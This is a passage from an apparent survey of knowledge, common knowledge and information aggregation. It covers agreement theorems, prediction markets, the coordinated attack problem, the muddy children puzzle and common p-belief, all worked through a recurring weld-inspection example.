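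Ostrovsky proves that if the security is separable, the forecast converges in every equilibrium to the value that the traders' combined information implies, whatever their prior. If it is non-separable, some prior has an equilibrium in which the forecast does not converge to that value. For E, everyone forecasts 1/2 forever, and nobody can gain by deviating.

The argument that separability is enough uses a hypothetical outsider who watches the forecasts and knows the traders' strategies. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled with X still in doubt, separability would mean that some trader could expect a profit from changing the forecast, and this profit would not shrink towards zero as trading went on. A trader who never took it would not be maximising their payment, so X cannot stay in doubt in equilibrium.

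The theorem doesn't specify how long pooling takes. It applies to every equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that one exists, and Ostrovsky leaves existence open for the case in which late payments count as much as early ones. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, add that small changes in the traders' private information can turn a separable security into a non-separable one. But if traders can buy further signals cheaply enough, they pool their information for nearly all securities. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that separability no longer guarantees pooling when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that uncertainty. The market maker's opening price can then influence how much information comes out, and their experiment with prediction markets confirmed both effects.

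### Who speaks at once and who waits

Whether traders reveal their information early depends on whether their signals are substitutes or complements. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call signals substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the others, and complements if each is worth more. They measure a signal's worth by how much it improves the expected result of a decision, such as the expected score of a forecast.

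Under the squared-error rule, knowing only the rod's alloy or only the plate's doesn't improve a forecast about E. Learning both raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1, so the signals are complements. For S, Ben's gauge adds about 0.053 to the expected score on its own and nothing after Ann's dye. Ann's dye adds 0.24 on its own and 0.187 after Ben's gauge, so these signals are substitutes.

Traders whose information is substitutes want to speak first, before someone else's forecast makes their own information less valuable, while traders with complements want the others to go first. If Ann reveals which rod she has, Ben can work out whether the alloys match and earn the whole 0.25, so she would rather wait for him to reveal his and earn it herself.

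Chen and Waggoner prove that in every equilibrium, traders reveal everything immediately if their signals are strict, strong substitutes, and delay as long as possible if their signals are strict, strong complements. The strong definitions also cover partial and deliberately blurred disclosures, because a trader can reveal part of a signal and keep the rest. The converses also hold. For example, if the signals are not strong substitutes, then for some order of arrival no equilibrium pools the information immediately.

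Chen and Waggoner show that a designer cannot always choose a scoring rule that turns given signals into substitutes. They also find no signals, apart from trivial cases, that are substitutes for every decision.

### The cost of reaching agreement

The 1982 theorem allows the number of turns to grow with the number of states, so it helps little when there are millions. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson required only that the two agents' opinions come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now a small probability of failure. He showed that they need at most on the order of 1/(ε²δ) messages, however large the state space.

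Even when agents need to exchange only a few messages, those messages may be hard to compute. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, point out that Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power relies on a method for calculating correct posteriors, and that this method may be impractical. The procedure also uses the method a number of times that grows faster than exponentially in 1/ε.

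Collina and colleagues replace full Bayesian updating with a condition that agents can check against their records. In their example, a doctor and a predictive model exchange forecasts about a different patient each day and learn the outcome later that day. The model is conversation-calibrated if, in each round, the average outcome is v over the days when it forecasts v right after the doctor forecasts v′. The doctor must meet the same condition. Bayesians with a correct prior satisfy it automatically, but an agent can also satisfy it without a prior.

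If both agents are conversation-calibrated and there are enough days, their opinions come within ε of each other on a fraction 1 − δ of the days after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the upper bound is 1,000 rounds.

This is because disagreement improves accuracy. When the model answers v′ with v, and the average outcome on such days is v, replacing v′ by v lowers the mean squared error on those days by (v − v′)², which is at least ε² while v and v′ are at least ε apart. If a fraction δ of all conversations were still going at round K, each round so far would have lowered the average error over all days by at least δε². The average error cannot start above 1 or fall below 0, so K cannot be much more than 1/(ε²δ).

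If the agents exchange recommended actions instead of numbers, the bound falls to 1/(εδ), regardless of how many quantities the forecast covers. For n agents exchanging numerical forecasts, the bound is 2n/(ε²δ). *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) proves an approximate long-run version of the 1982 result that also covers noisy announcements.

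Calibrated agents don't need a common prior, but they do need a record of outcomes. Ann and Ben could use the method only if somebody cut open each weld afterwards. Calibration also doesn't make them pool what they know. If they both always forecast 1/2 for E over a long series of joints, they are calibrated and agree at once, but their squared error stays at 0.25 even though together they know every answer. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) notes that the 2024 work "says nothing about information aggregation" and develops protocols for it. The alloy example implies that any result about aggregation must assume something about how the information is divided among the agents.

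### Markets with no outcome to wait for

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, do without the outcome altogether. Agents arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last k agents receive a flat fee, and the final forecast, r, takes the place of the truth when the market pays everyone else. An agent who moved the forecast from q₀ to q receives

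r log(q / q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)).

For any fixed r this is highest at q = r, so an agent whose own report has no effect on r should report the r it expects, which may differ from its own belief. Suppose Ann has found a crack and the market scores her against a private forecast by Ben. Ben will report either 0.467 or 1, and given what Ann knows, his expected report is 0.689. She should therefore report 0.689, although she is certain of the crack.

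Letting Ben see Ann's report creates a different problem. If he had no gauge and believed her, she would earn the most by saying "no crack" about every weld. With an opening forecast of 0.60, agreeing on 0 earns her log(1/0.4), or 0.916, while agreeing on 1 earns her log(1/0.6), or 0.511.

Srinivasan and colleagues solve both problems by giving the final agent enough information that Ann does not have. At least k further agents, each with their own signal, speak after anyone whose payment depends on r. Ann's influence on the final forecast shrinks exponentially as k grows, so the r she expects approaches her real belief. If each agent has a yes-or-no clue that is right with probability 0.7, then by their formula honesty is strictly best when k is 6. When two possible signals lead to nearly the same belief, k must be larger, because an agent can more easily pass one off as the other.

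If k is large enough, it is an equilibrium for everyone to report truthfully and to believe that the earlier agents did. The final forecast then combines all the agents' signals. In other, uninformative equilibria, everybody repeats the same number. Nobody then improves on the forecast before theirs, so the scored agents earn nothing.

These results depend on strong assumptions about the agents' information. The agents must have common knowledge of their prior and of each other's rationality. Different signals must lead to different posteriors, which rules out the alloy example, where both of Ann's observations lead to 1/2. The signals must be independent given the outcome, and every signal must have some minimum probability whether the event is true or false. Ann's dye violates this last condition because it never shows a crack in a sound weld. The results also require a large pool of informed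 agents, and the weld has only two inspectors.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* contains no experiment and calls empirical tests the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, is sceptical of self-resolving markets. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes correctly, but the review does not treat this as evidence for self-resolution, because the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results.

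## From 1984: knowledge and announcements among machines that exchange messages

When Ann and Ben trade forecasts, each announcement reaches the other at once, and both can count on that. Computers in a network have no such guarantee, because a message may arrive late or never, and often the sender cannot tell which. Network designers had long talked as if machines knew things. They would say, for example, that once the sender receives a confirmation, it "knows" that the packet has arrived and can delete its copy. But they left such talk out of their formal proofs. Halpern and Moses, who first presented their work in 1984, gave this talk of knowledge an exact meaning.

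### Knowledge that the analyst ascribes

*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) sets out a simple version. A run is a complete history of one possible execution of the system, and a point is a run together with a time. Points are used here as states are for the weld. At each point every machine has a local state, all the information it has at that moment. Two points belong to the same cell of a machine's partition if its local state is the same at both. Knowledge then works as it does for Ann and Ben.

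Suppose one machine sends another a message, which either arrives or gets lost. The sender's local state is "sent" in both runs, so the two points share a cell and the sender does not know whether the message arrived. The receiver's local state is "received" in only one of them, so if the message arrives, the receiver knows it. If the analyst had listed only runs in which messages arrive within a second, a sender with a clock would know after one second that its message had arrived, even without confirmation. A machine's knowledge therefore depends on which runs the analyst considers possible.

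The analyst ascribes this knowledge from outside, so the machine need not store the fact or compute it. By this definition, a machine knows any fact that follows from its records, even if deriving it would take centuries. Even a machine whose local state never changes knows every fact that holds at all points. Halpern and Moses accept these consequences for most purposes, but add that an analyst who wants to predict what a machine can do may need a definition that accounts for its computing power.

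The analyst also chooses what counts as a machine's local state. One choice is the current contents of its memory, which allows the machine to forget. Another is a full record of every message it has sent and received, so that it never forgets and knows at least as much as it would under any other choice. Halpern and Moses use full records to prove that a task is impossible, because a task that a machine cannot do with a full record is also impossible when it keeps less information.

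### The rules of S5 and the fixed point

Knowledge defined by cells obeys a set of rules that logicians call S5:

- whatever an agent knows is true;
- an agent who knows one fact, and knows that it implies another, knows the other as well;
- an agent who knows a fact knows that they know it;
- an agent who does not know a fact knows that they do not know it;
- every agent knows whatever holds at all points.

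In *Comparing Knowledge*, Baltag and Smets (2025) also study agents who know less about their own knowledge. Dropping the fourth rule gives the weaker logic S4, and dropping the third as well gives KT. Crescenzi's Bob, who fails to notice his own ignorance, breaks the fourth rule. The second and fifth rules make every agent a perfect logician. That is harmless when we describe what a machine's records imply, but much less so when we predict what a person will conclude.

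Distributed knowledge, which is truth at every point that no member of the group can rule out, follows the same five rules.

Common knowledge follows these rules too, and it has its own fixed-point rule: a fact is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both the fact and that it is common knowledge. In symbols, with E for "everyone knows" and C for common knowledge, C(S) = E(S ∩ C(S)). This looks circular as a definition, and the equation X = E(S ∩ X) may have several solutions. If Ann and Ben both use the dye, for example, the empty event and {2, 3} are both solutions. Common knowledge is the largest solution, here {2, 3}.

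A second rule, the induction rule, makes common knowledge easier to prove. Suppose that whenever an event F occurs, everyone knows that F has occurred and that S is true. Then whenever F occurs, S is common knowledge. The rule holds because no step through anybody's cell leads out of F, so no chain of such steps, of any length, does either. F plays the same role as a basis in Lewis's account.

### Two generals and a messenger

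The computer scientist Jim Gray described the coordinated attack problem in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills above a valley that the enemy holds. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals, A and B, have no plan yet, and neither will attack if no message gets through. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may be captured on the way.

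General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows. B sends back a confirmation, which also arrives. Now A knows that B knows, but B cannot tell whether the confirmation got through. If it did not, A will stay in camp, so B will not risk attacking. Every delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge, and whoever sent the last one does not know whether it arrived.

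This leaves open whether a better protocol would work. A protocol is a rule that determines what each general does, given his own record of messages and the time on his clock. Halpern and Moses prove in two parts that no protocol works.

The first half shows that under any protocol that guarantees a joint attack, the attack is common knowledge when it happens. Suppose both generals are attacking at some point. A's record is the same at every point in his cell, so he attacks at all of them. He never attacks alone under the protocol, so B attacks at all of them too. A therefore knows that both are attacking, and by the same reasoning so does B. So whenever both attack, both know it, and by the induction rule it is common knowledge.

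The second half starts from any point at which d messages have arrived. Suppose the last of them went to B. A has received nothing since, so his record would be the same if the enemy had captured that messenger and B had heard nothing more. The actual point and this alternative are therefore in the same cell of A's partition, and in the alternative at most d − 1 messages have arrived. The same step applies to the last message that arrived in the alternative, using B's cell if A received it. After at most d steps, the chain reaches a point at which no message has arrived, and there nobody attacks. An event that is common knowledge must hold at the end of every chain, so the attack was not common knowledge at the starting point. By the first half, the generals were not attacking there.

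So if a protocol guarantees that neither general attacks alone, neither will ever attack, even if every messenger gets through. More generally, when a channel may lose any message, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any communication. For example, if both generals can see the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five that it is five. But as *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out, it never becomes common knowledge that a message has arrived.

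Real machines have finitely many local states, so a finite number of levels of knowledge is enough for common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues note that the generals cannot reach even that finite level, so the infinite number of levels does not explain why they fail to coordinate. The theorem does depend on requiring a guarantee that they will attack together. Generals who accept a small risk of attacking alone face a different problem, which economists later studied as the electronic mail game.

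### Why common knowledge arrives all at once

Common knowledge can fail to arise even when no message ever gets lost. By the fixed-point rule, when a fact is common knowledge, everybody knows that it is. Ann therefore cannot know that the fact is common knowledge before Ben does. So when a fact becomes common knowledge, the local states of all the agents must change at the same time.

Fagin and colleagues give an example in which slight uncertainty about timing prevents common knowledge. Ann sends Ben an undated message, and both know that delivery takes at most one second. After one second, Ann knows that Ben has the message. But when Ben receives it, she may have only just sent it, so he must wait a second to be sure she knows he has it. Ann must allow for the slowest delivery, so she can't be sure that Ben has reached this conclusion until two seconds after sending. Each further round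 of "Ann knows that Ben knows" takes another second. After a minute sixty rounds hold, but common knowledge requires infinitely many. Cutting the maximum delay to a nanosecond would make the rounds pass faster, but Ann and Ben would still never complete them all.

If Ann and Ben share a clock and Ann writes the sending time on the message, its content becomes common knowledge one second after that time. Both then know that the message must have arrived, both know that the other knows, and so on.

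Real clocks never agree perfectly, and two people in the same room do not take in a remark at exactly the same instant. On a fine enough time scale, no new fact becomes common knowledge, not even an agreement sealed with a handshake. Yet people make and keep agreements. Economists call this conflict the Halpern–Moses paradox.

Fagin and colleagues offer two ways out of it. The first is to measure time more coarsely. A model in which everyone hears a remark in the same "round" works if the task does not require agents to act at exactly the same instant. The second is to require less than common knowledge. If the divisions only need to attack within an hour of each other, and the messenger is certain to arrive within an hour, A can send the order and attack at once, and B can attack when he receives it. In the corresponding state of knowledge, there is some one-hour interval within which each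 general comes to know both the fact and that this state holds. If the messenger may be captured, the generals cannot guarantee even that they will attack within an hour of each other.

Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, change the definition of common knowledge. They tie each agent's knowledge to an event that the agent can observe, such as sending or receiving a message. Suppose Ann sends Ben a message. A fact is common knowledge between them if, when she sends it, Ann knows that Ben will know, when he receives it, that she knew the fact when she sent it, and so on without end. The two events may be hours apart. In one of their examples, a carrier pigeon takes between seven and eight hours to deliver a note, and the note's contents are common knowledge in this sense as long as pigeons always arrive.

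They prove that sending a message creates such common knowledge of its content exactly when sending and receipt co-occur, meaning that in every possible history either both happen or neither does. This requires guaranteed delivery. Their definition also supports an agreement theorem like Aumann's. They add uncertain delivery times to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's exchange of opinions. Common knowledge of the posteriors in the old sense may then never arise, but under mild conditions it does arise in the new sense, and the posteriors agree.

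The new definition doesn't help Gray's generals, because a captured messenger means that one event happened without the other. It also doesn't make simultaneous action possible by itself. Gonczarowski and Moses describe two generals who attack together at sundown after a messenger has crossed at an unknown speed, but they rely on both being able to see the sun set. The new definition helps with actions that agents can take at their own times. Economists usually assume, for example, that the rules of a payment scheme are common knowledge once the designer has announced them. Agents who read the announcement at slightly different and uncertain moments never gain common knowledge under the old definition, but they do under the new one, provided that either all of them are sure to read it or none of them will.

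### What a public announcement does

Suppose now everyone hears an announcement at once, believes it and can see that the others have heard it. Public announcement logic, which began with the logician Jan Plaza, treats this as a change to the model. The announcement removes every state where the announced sentence is false, and each agent's cells keep only the remaining states (van Ditmarsch, 2025). When Ann announces that the weld has a crack, state 1 disappears, and Ben's cells become {2} and {3}.

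The muddy children puzzle shows how much such an announcement can do even when everyone already knows its content. Three children, a, b and c, can each see the others' foreheads but not their own. In the true state, written 110, a and b have muddy foreheads and c has a clean one. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy." He then asks those who know whether they are muddy to step forward, and repeats the request until everyone has done so. The children reason perfectly and are truthful, and they all know this about each other.

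| Event | States it rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|
| The father speaks | 000 | the other seven |
| First request: nobody steps forward | 100, 010, 001 | 110, 101, 011, 111 |
| Second request: a and b step forward | 101, 011, 111 | 110 |
| Third request: c steps forward | none | 110 |

If only one child were muddy, that child would see two clean faces and step forward at the first request. Nobody does, so at least two are muddy. Child a sees mud on b and none on c, and so knows that a is muddy too. Child b reasons in the same way, and both step forward at the second request. Child c sees two muddy faces and at first cannot tell 110 from 111, but in 111 nobody would have stepped forward at the second request, so c now knows that c is clean. van Ditmarsch (2026), in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, notes that the wording of the request matters, since c never steps forward if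 the father asks only those who know that they *are* muddy.

All three children could see mud before their father spoke, so they already knew what he announced. But a could not rule out 010, where b would see no mud, so a did not know that b knew. The announcement adds this missing level of knowledge and all the higher ones. Without it, the state 000 stays in the model, and no child can work out whether they are muddy in any state. Their failure to step forward then rules nothing out, however often the father asks. Halpern and Moses show that with k muddy children, k − 1 levels of mutual knowledge hold before the announcement and the children need k. Telling each child separately and in secret would not help.

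The method depends on the children's replies being true, but nobody checks them. Suppose the true state is 010. Child b sees two clean faces and knows that he is the muddy one, but he is embarrassed and stays where he is. Child a, who sees mud only on b, takes his silence as proof of a second muddy child and concludes that it must be her. Child c concludes the same about himself. At the second request, a and c both step forward, each certain of being muddy, though both are clean. This cannot happen in the model, which assumes that every announcement is true.

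### Announcements that undo themselves

Plain facts about the weld or the children's foreheads become common knowledge when somebody truthfully announces them in public, but sentences about what people know may not.

Suppose the weld has a shallow crack, and a foreman who has seen both the dye and the gauge tells Ben in front of Ann, "The weld has a crack, and you do not know it." This is true. The weld has a crack at states 2 and 3, and Ben does not know it at states 1 and 2, so the sentence describes the event {2}. The announcement removes states 1 and 3. In the model that remains, Ben knows that there is a crack, so the second half of the sentence is now false, and so is the whole. (Ann could not have said it honestly herself, because for all she knows Ben's gauge has moved.)

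Philosophers call this a Moore sentence, after G. E. Moore. Nobody can know it after hearing it, since nobody can know a falsehood. But it does become common knowledge that the sentence was true just before the foreman spoke. The same effect occurs in the muddy children puzzle. After the father's announcement in state 110, "none of us knows whether they are muddy" is true. The children's failure to step forward makes this public, and a and b then know whether they are muddy. A designer who asks agents about each other's knowledge therefore has to record when each report was true, because publishing a report can make it out of date.

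### What a group knows and what it would know after talking

The 2015 survey *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* describes distributed knowledge as the knowledge that would emerge if a group's members could communicate.

That is a good first approximation, but it can fail for sentences about what the members know. At state 2, "Ben does not know S" is distributed knowledge only until Ann tells him about the crack. "Ben knows that the crack is shallow" cannot be distributed knowledge before they talk, because it is false then, but it is true afterwards.

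Ågotnes and Wáng therefore add a separate operator for what holds after a group has shared everything, which they call resolving its distributed knowledge. *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (2026) defines each member's new cell as the overlap of all the members' old cells, while outsiders keep the cells they had. No state disappears, unlike after a public announcement. The members end up with identical partitions, so any plain fact that was distributed knowledge among them becomes common knowledge. A foreman who sees Ann and Ben compare notes but hears nothing still does not know whether there is a crack, but he knows that Ann and Ben know.

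Resolution assumes that the members share their whole cells. Two inspectors who only tell each other "1/2" about the alloys, as in the example of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, have not resolved anything.

It also assumes that what the members know is beyond doubt. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025), in *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)*, study fallible knowledge, which an agent has when true evidence supports a belief and none of the agent's other evidence contradicts it. Suppose Ann has found a faint mark that really does come from a crack, while Ben has a certificate that wrongly describes the weld as sound. On her own, Ann knows that there is a crack. When they pool their evidence, the mark and the certificate conflict, so the pair does not know it. Baltag and colleagues defend this result on the grounds that agents with fallible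 knowledge cannot tell which of their beliefs amount to knowledge, so the best they can do is share all their evidence, including any that is misleading. Evidence in the form of partitions is never misleading, so no knowledge is lost when agents pool it.

Other recent work compares and combines groups. Suppose Ann can identify the rod's alloy, Ben can identify the plate's, and a third inspector, Clara, can tell only whether the two alloys match. No inspector knows both alloys, but any two can identify both by pooling what they know, and the third then has nothing to add. Baltag and Smets use the same pattern, with a penny and a quarter in a closed box, as an example for a logic that includes statements such as "this group knows at least as much as that one".

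Shi (2025), in *Logic of (Common or Distributed)\* Knowledge*, allows common and distributed knowledge to be combined in any order, for groups made up of groups. The order matters. If Clara learns everything that is common knowledge between Ann and Ben, she gains nothing, because they have no common knowledge about the alloys. If instead Ann and Ben each look at Clara's result, and all three know that they do, both can work out both alloys, and the answer is common knowledge between them. Shi shows that the second procedure always yields at least as much knowledge as the first. He also covers cases where agents are unsure who has looked at what. If Ben looks at Clara's result in secret, he learns both alloys, but Ann does not know this, so the answer is not common knowledge even if she has looked too.

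## From 1989: coordination when knowledge is only nearly common

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes a case in which no number of confirmations is enough, although one would expect ten or twenty to be enough for Gray's generals if they accepted a small risk of attacking alone. Two players face one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which. Even when a long list of statements of the form "I know that you know that I know" is true, the players' position is very different from having common knowledge.

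### The electronic mail game

The version below applies Rubinstein's reasoning to the weld example, with simpler payoffs. Ann has her dye, Ben has no gauge, and the prior probability of a crack is still 0.60. Repairing a crack takes two people. If the weld is cracked, the payoffs are as follows, with Ann's first.

| | Ben repairs | Ben leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann repairs | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| Ann leaves it | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

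An agent who starts repairing a sound weld loses 2, whatever the other does. Leaving the weld alone always yields 0, so it is the safe action. If b is the probability an agent assigns to the weld being cracked and the other agent repairing it, the expected payoff from repairing is b − 2(1 − b), which is positive only if b is above 2/3. If the crack were common knowledge, both repairing and both leaving it alone would be strict equilibria.

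Ann and Ben sit in separate rooms. When the dye shows a crack, Ann's computer sends a message to Ben's, which automatically confirms it. Ann's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message gets lost with probability e, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Ann and Ben each see only how many messages their own computer has sent.

In state 0, the weld is sound. In state n, for n ≥ 1, the weld is cracked and the computers sent n messages, the last of which was lost. Ann's cells are {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, and Ben's are {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on. If Ann's computer has sent one message, either that message was lost (state 1) or Ben's reply was (state 2). State 2 is only 1 − e times as likely as state 1, because Ann's message must first have arrived. Ann therefore gives probability 1/(2 − e) to the loss of her own message. Either agent gives the same probability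 to the loss of their own latest message, however many they have sent. This probability is above one half for every positive e. For example, it is 0.526 if e is 0.1.

With e at 0.1, the argument runs as follows.

1. In state 0, Ann knows that the weld is sound and leaves it alone.
2. If Ben has received nothing, he gives state 0 the probability 0.40 / 0.46, or 0.870, so he leaves the weld alone.
3. If Ann's computer has sent one message, she gives probability 0.526 to state 1, where Ben has received nothing and does not repair. Even if he would repair in state 2, repairing would pay her 0.474 − 2 × 0.526 = −0.579 on average. She leaves the weld alone.
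4. If Ben's computer has sent one message, he gives probability 0.526 to state 2, where Ann does not repair. He leaves the weld alone too, and the same step then applies to Ann's next cell, and to every cell after it.

Ann and Ben never repair a crack, however many messages arrive. When there is a crack, at least ten messages arrive about 35 per cent of the time. Ten levels of mutual knowledge then hold, yet they behave as if nobody had written. More reliable equipment does not help, because the probability in steps 3 and 4 is still 0.50025 when only one message in a thousand gets lost.

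The result depends on the payoffs. If Ann lost 0.5 instead of 2 from a futile repair, she would repair whenever she thought the probability of Ben helping was above 1/3, and step 3 would fail. The argument works when each agent will act only if they think the other is more likely than not, by some margin, to join in. *Faulty Communication*, a study of variations on the game, finds that coordination still fails with more realistic timing of the messages, and in groups of more than two players who never all meet at once.

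### Common p-belief

The failure to coordinate comes from how the messages are sent. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) introduces a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and they can then coordinate even though the game is at most mutual knowledge.

Suppose a foreman tests the weld and, if it is cracked, sends one message to Ann and one to Ben. Each message is lost with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and neither recipient confirms receipt. If Ann gets her message, she knows there is a crack and believes with probability 0.9 that Ben got his. If Ben repairs whenever he gets a message, Ann's expected payoff from repairing is then 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. If she gets no message, the probability that there is a crack and Ben has heard of it is only about 0.12, so she leaves the weld alone. Ben reasons in the same way, so repairing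 after a message is an equilibrium. Ann never knows that Ben knows about the crack, but they can coordinate with one level of mutual knowledge, even though ten levels were not enough in Rubinstein's game.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, supplied the concept that separates the two cases. An agent p-believes an event if its posterior for the event is at least p. The other definitions, as Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, states them, are:

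- an event F is evident p-belief if every agent p-believes F whenever F occurs;
- an event C is common p-belief at a state if that state lies in some evident p-belief event F, and every agent p-believes C whenever F occurs.

The event F plays the same role here that a cell of the meet plays for common knowledge. When p is 1 and every state has positive probability, F must contain all of every cell it touches, so it is a union of cells of the meet. When p is lower, F may contain only part of a cell, as long as that part has at least a share p of the cell's probability. Monderer and Samet proved that the definition is equivalent to an infinite list of conditions: everyone p-believes C, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes C, and so on.

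In the example with the foreman's messages, let F be the event that both messages arrive. Whenever F occurs, each agent gives it probability 0.9 and knows about the crack, so the crack is common 0.9-belief. In the electronic mail game, any candidate for F has a lowest-numbered state, n, which cannot be 0 because Ann knows in state 0 that there is no crack. In state n, one of the agents has the cell {n − 1, n}. Since n − 1 is outside F, that agent gives F a probability of at most 0.474. The crack is therefore never common p-belief for any p above 0.474. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, uses the same partitions to show that an event can have many levels of mutual knowledge and still never be common p-belief for any p of one half or more.

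Common p-belief is enough for coordination when p is high compared with the risk. Suppose F contains only states where the weld is cracked, and everyone who p-believes F repairs. Whenever F occurs, everyone p-believes it, so everyone repairs. An agent who p-believes F therefore expects the other to repair with probability at least p, and earns at least 3p − 2 on average. This is positive if p is above 2/3. Agents who don't p-believe F may then want to repair as well, which only makes repairing more attractive. *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information* shows more generally that an equilibrium roughly survives a change in the agents' information if there is enough common belief that the old and new information are similar.

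The word "everyone" must appear at each level of the endless list. Morris compares common p-belief with iterated p-belief, where Ann p-believes the event, p-believes that Ben p-believes it, p-believes that Ben p-believes that she p-believes it, and so on, and the same holds for Ben. The two lists are equivalent for knowledge but not for p-belief, because someone can give each of two events a probability of 0.6 and give less than 0.6 to both occurring. In Morris's example there are six equally likely states. Agent 1's cells are {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}, agent 2's are {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}, and the event is {1, 2, 3}. At state 3 the event is iterated 0.6-belief, but it is not common 0.6-belief at any state. Both agents 0.6-believe the event only at states 1 and 3, and both 0.6-believe that they both do only at state 3. The next level fails there because agent 2 gives state 3 a probability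 of 1/3.

More information can also reduce common belief. Suppose the prior probability of a crack is 0.9 and nobody tests anything or sends any messages. The crack is then common 0.9-belief, and if both agents repair every weld, each earns 0.7 on average. If Ann gets her dye and the computers start exchanging messages, the earlier induction applies and both earn nothing. Morris calls an event weak common p-belief if it is common p-belief given the agents' actual information or some coarser version of it.

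Limiting what the screens show can therefore restore coordination. Suppose Ann's screen shows any count of two or more as "several", and Ben's shows any count of one or more as "some". Ann's last cell becomes {3, 4, 5, ...} and Ben's {2, 3, 4, ...}. When Ben sees "some", he gives probability 0.9 to Ann seeing "several", and when Ann sees "several", she knows what Ben sees, so both can then repair.

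### Noise and the trivial meet

Exact common knowledge is also fragile in models without computers. Suppose Ann's and Ben's readings can occur in any combination, however rare some combinations are. Take any two pairs of readings, (a, b) and (a′, b′). Ann cannot tell (a, b) from (a, b′), and Ben cannot tell (a, b′) from (a′, b′). Two such steps therefore connect any two pairs, so the meet has a single cell, and the only facts about the readings that are common knowledge are those that hold in every state.

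When Ann and Ben both used a perfect dye, S was common knowledge whenever it was true. Now suppose each of them applies the dye separately and misreads the result once in a hundred times, independently of the other. Any chance of error, however small, makes all four combinations of readings possible, so S is never common knowledge. But when both see a crack, each gives probability 0.983 to the other having seen one, and 0.993 to S, so S is common 0.983-belief. This level rises gradually as the error rate falls, reaching 0.998 at one in a thousand.

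### How far opinions can differ

Common p-belief also gives a graded version of the agreement theorem. Monderer and Samet showed that if two agents share a prior and their posteriors for an event are common p-belief, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman tightened the bound to 1 − p, so when p is 0.9 the posteriors can differ by at most 0.1.

His proof follows Aumann's with one extra step. Let F be the evident event, A the set of states where Ann p-believes F, and B the set of states where Ben does.

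1. As in Aumann's proof, the probability of the event X given A is Ann's posterior, r₁, and the probability of X given B is Ben's, r₂.
2. Given A, the probability of B is at least p, and given B, the probability of A is at least p.
3. Let t be the probability of X given that A and B both occur. Since the overlap makes up at least a share p of A, r₁ cannot be below pt, or above pt + (1 − p). The same limits apply to r₂.

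Both numbers lie in an interval of length 1 − p, so they differ by at most 1 − p. When p is 1, they are equal, which is Aumann's theorem.

Neeman uses a three-state example to show that the limit can't be improved further. His two partitions are Ann's and Ben's from the original weld example, and their original prior also reaches the limit. At state 2, where the crack is shallow, Ann's posterior for S is 1 and Ben's is 0.467, a difference of 0.533. State 2 is the only state with this pair of posteriors. Ann gives it probability 0.583 and Ben gives it 0.467, so the posteriors are common 0.467-belief. The limit is then 1 − 0.467 = 0.533, which equals the difference. The older limit of 2(1 − p) is more than 1 here, so it rules nothing out.

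In *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, Pacuit and Yang (2025) look for the weakest assumptions under which such a theorem still holds. They replace probabilities with a more general kind of measure, whose values need only be partially ordered, and give a proof that avoids multiplying probabilities.

In June 2026, Pawlowitsch and colleagues proposed a different measure of nearness, (δ, ε)-common knowledge, which also works when signals vary continuously. An event A is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event B if two conditions hold:

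- for each agent there is an event G, which the agent can always tell has occurred or not, such that the probability that exactly one of B and G occurs is at most δ times the probability of B;
- the probability that B occurs without A is at most ε times the probability of B.

The first condition means that both agents can nearly recognise B, and the second that B nearly guarantees A. In the example with two imperfect dyes, let B be the event that both agents see a crack. Ann cannot recognise B exactly, but she comes close by taking G to be the event that she sees a crack. G and B differ with probability 0.0099, and B has probability 0.588, so δ is about 0.017. Both agents see a crack in a sound weld so rarely that ε is below 0.0001.

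If the agents' posteriors are (δ, ε)-common knowledge on some event, they differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ), provided 3δ + 2ε is at most 1. With δ at 0.02 and ε at 0.01, this bound is 0.049. Since an exact posterior usually has probability zero when signals are continuous, the theorem also covers ranges of posteriors. For instance, it may be nearly common knowledge that Ann's posterior lies between 0.6 and 0.7 and Ben's between 0.8 and 0.9. Some number in Ann's range must then be within the bound of some number in Ben's. If the ranges are exactly common knowledge, they must overlap.

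The new measure is close to weak common p-belief. If an event is weak common p-belief with p = 0.95, it is (δ, ε)-common knowledge with δ and ε both about 0.053. Converting back gives only p = 0.90, so each conversion loses some strength. One advantage of the new definition is that the list built on "everyone" and the alternating list are equivalent again, as they are for knowledge.
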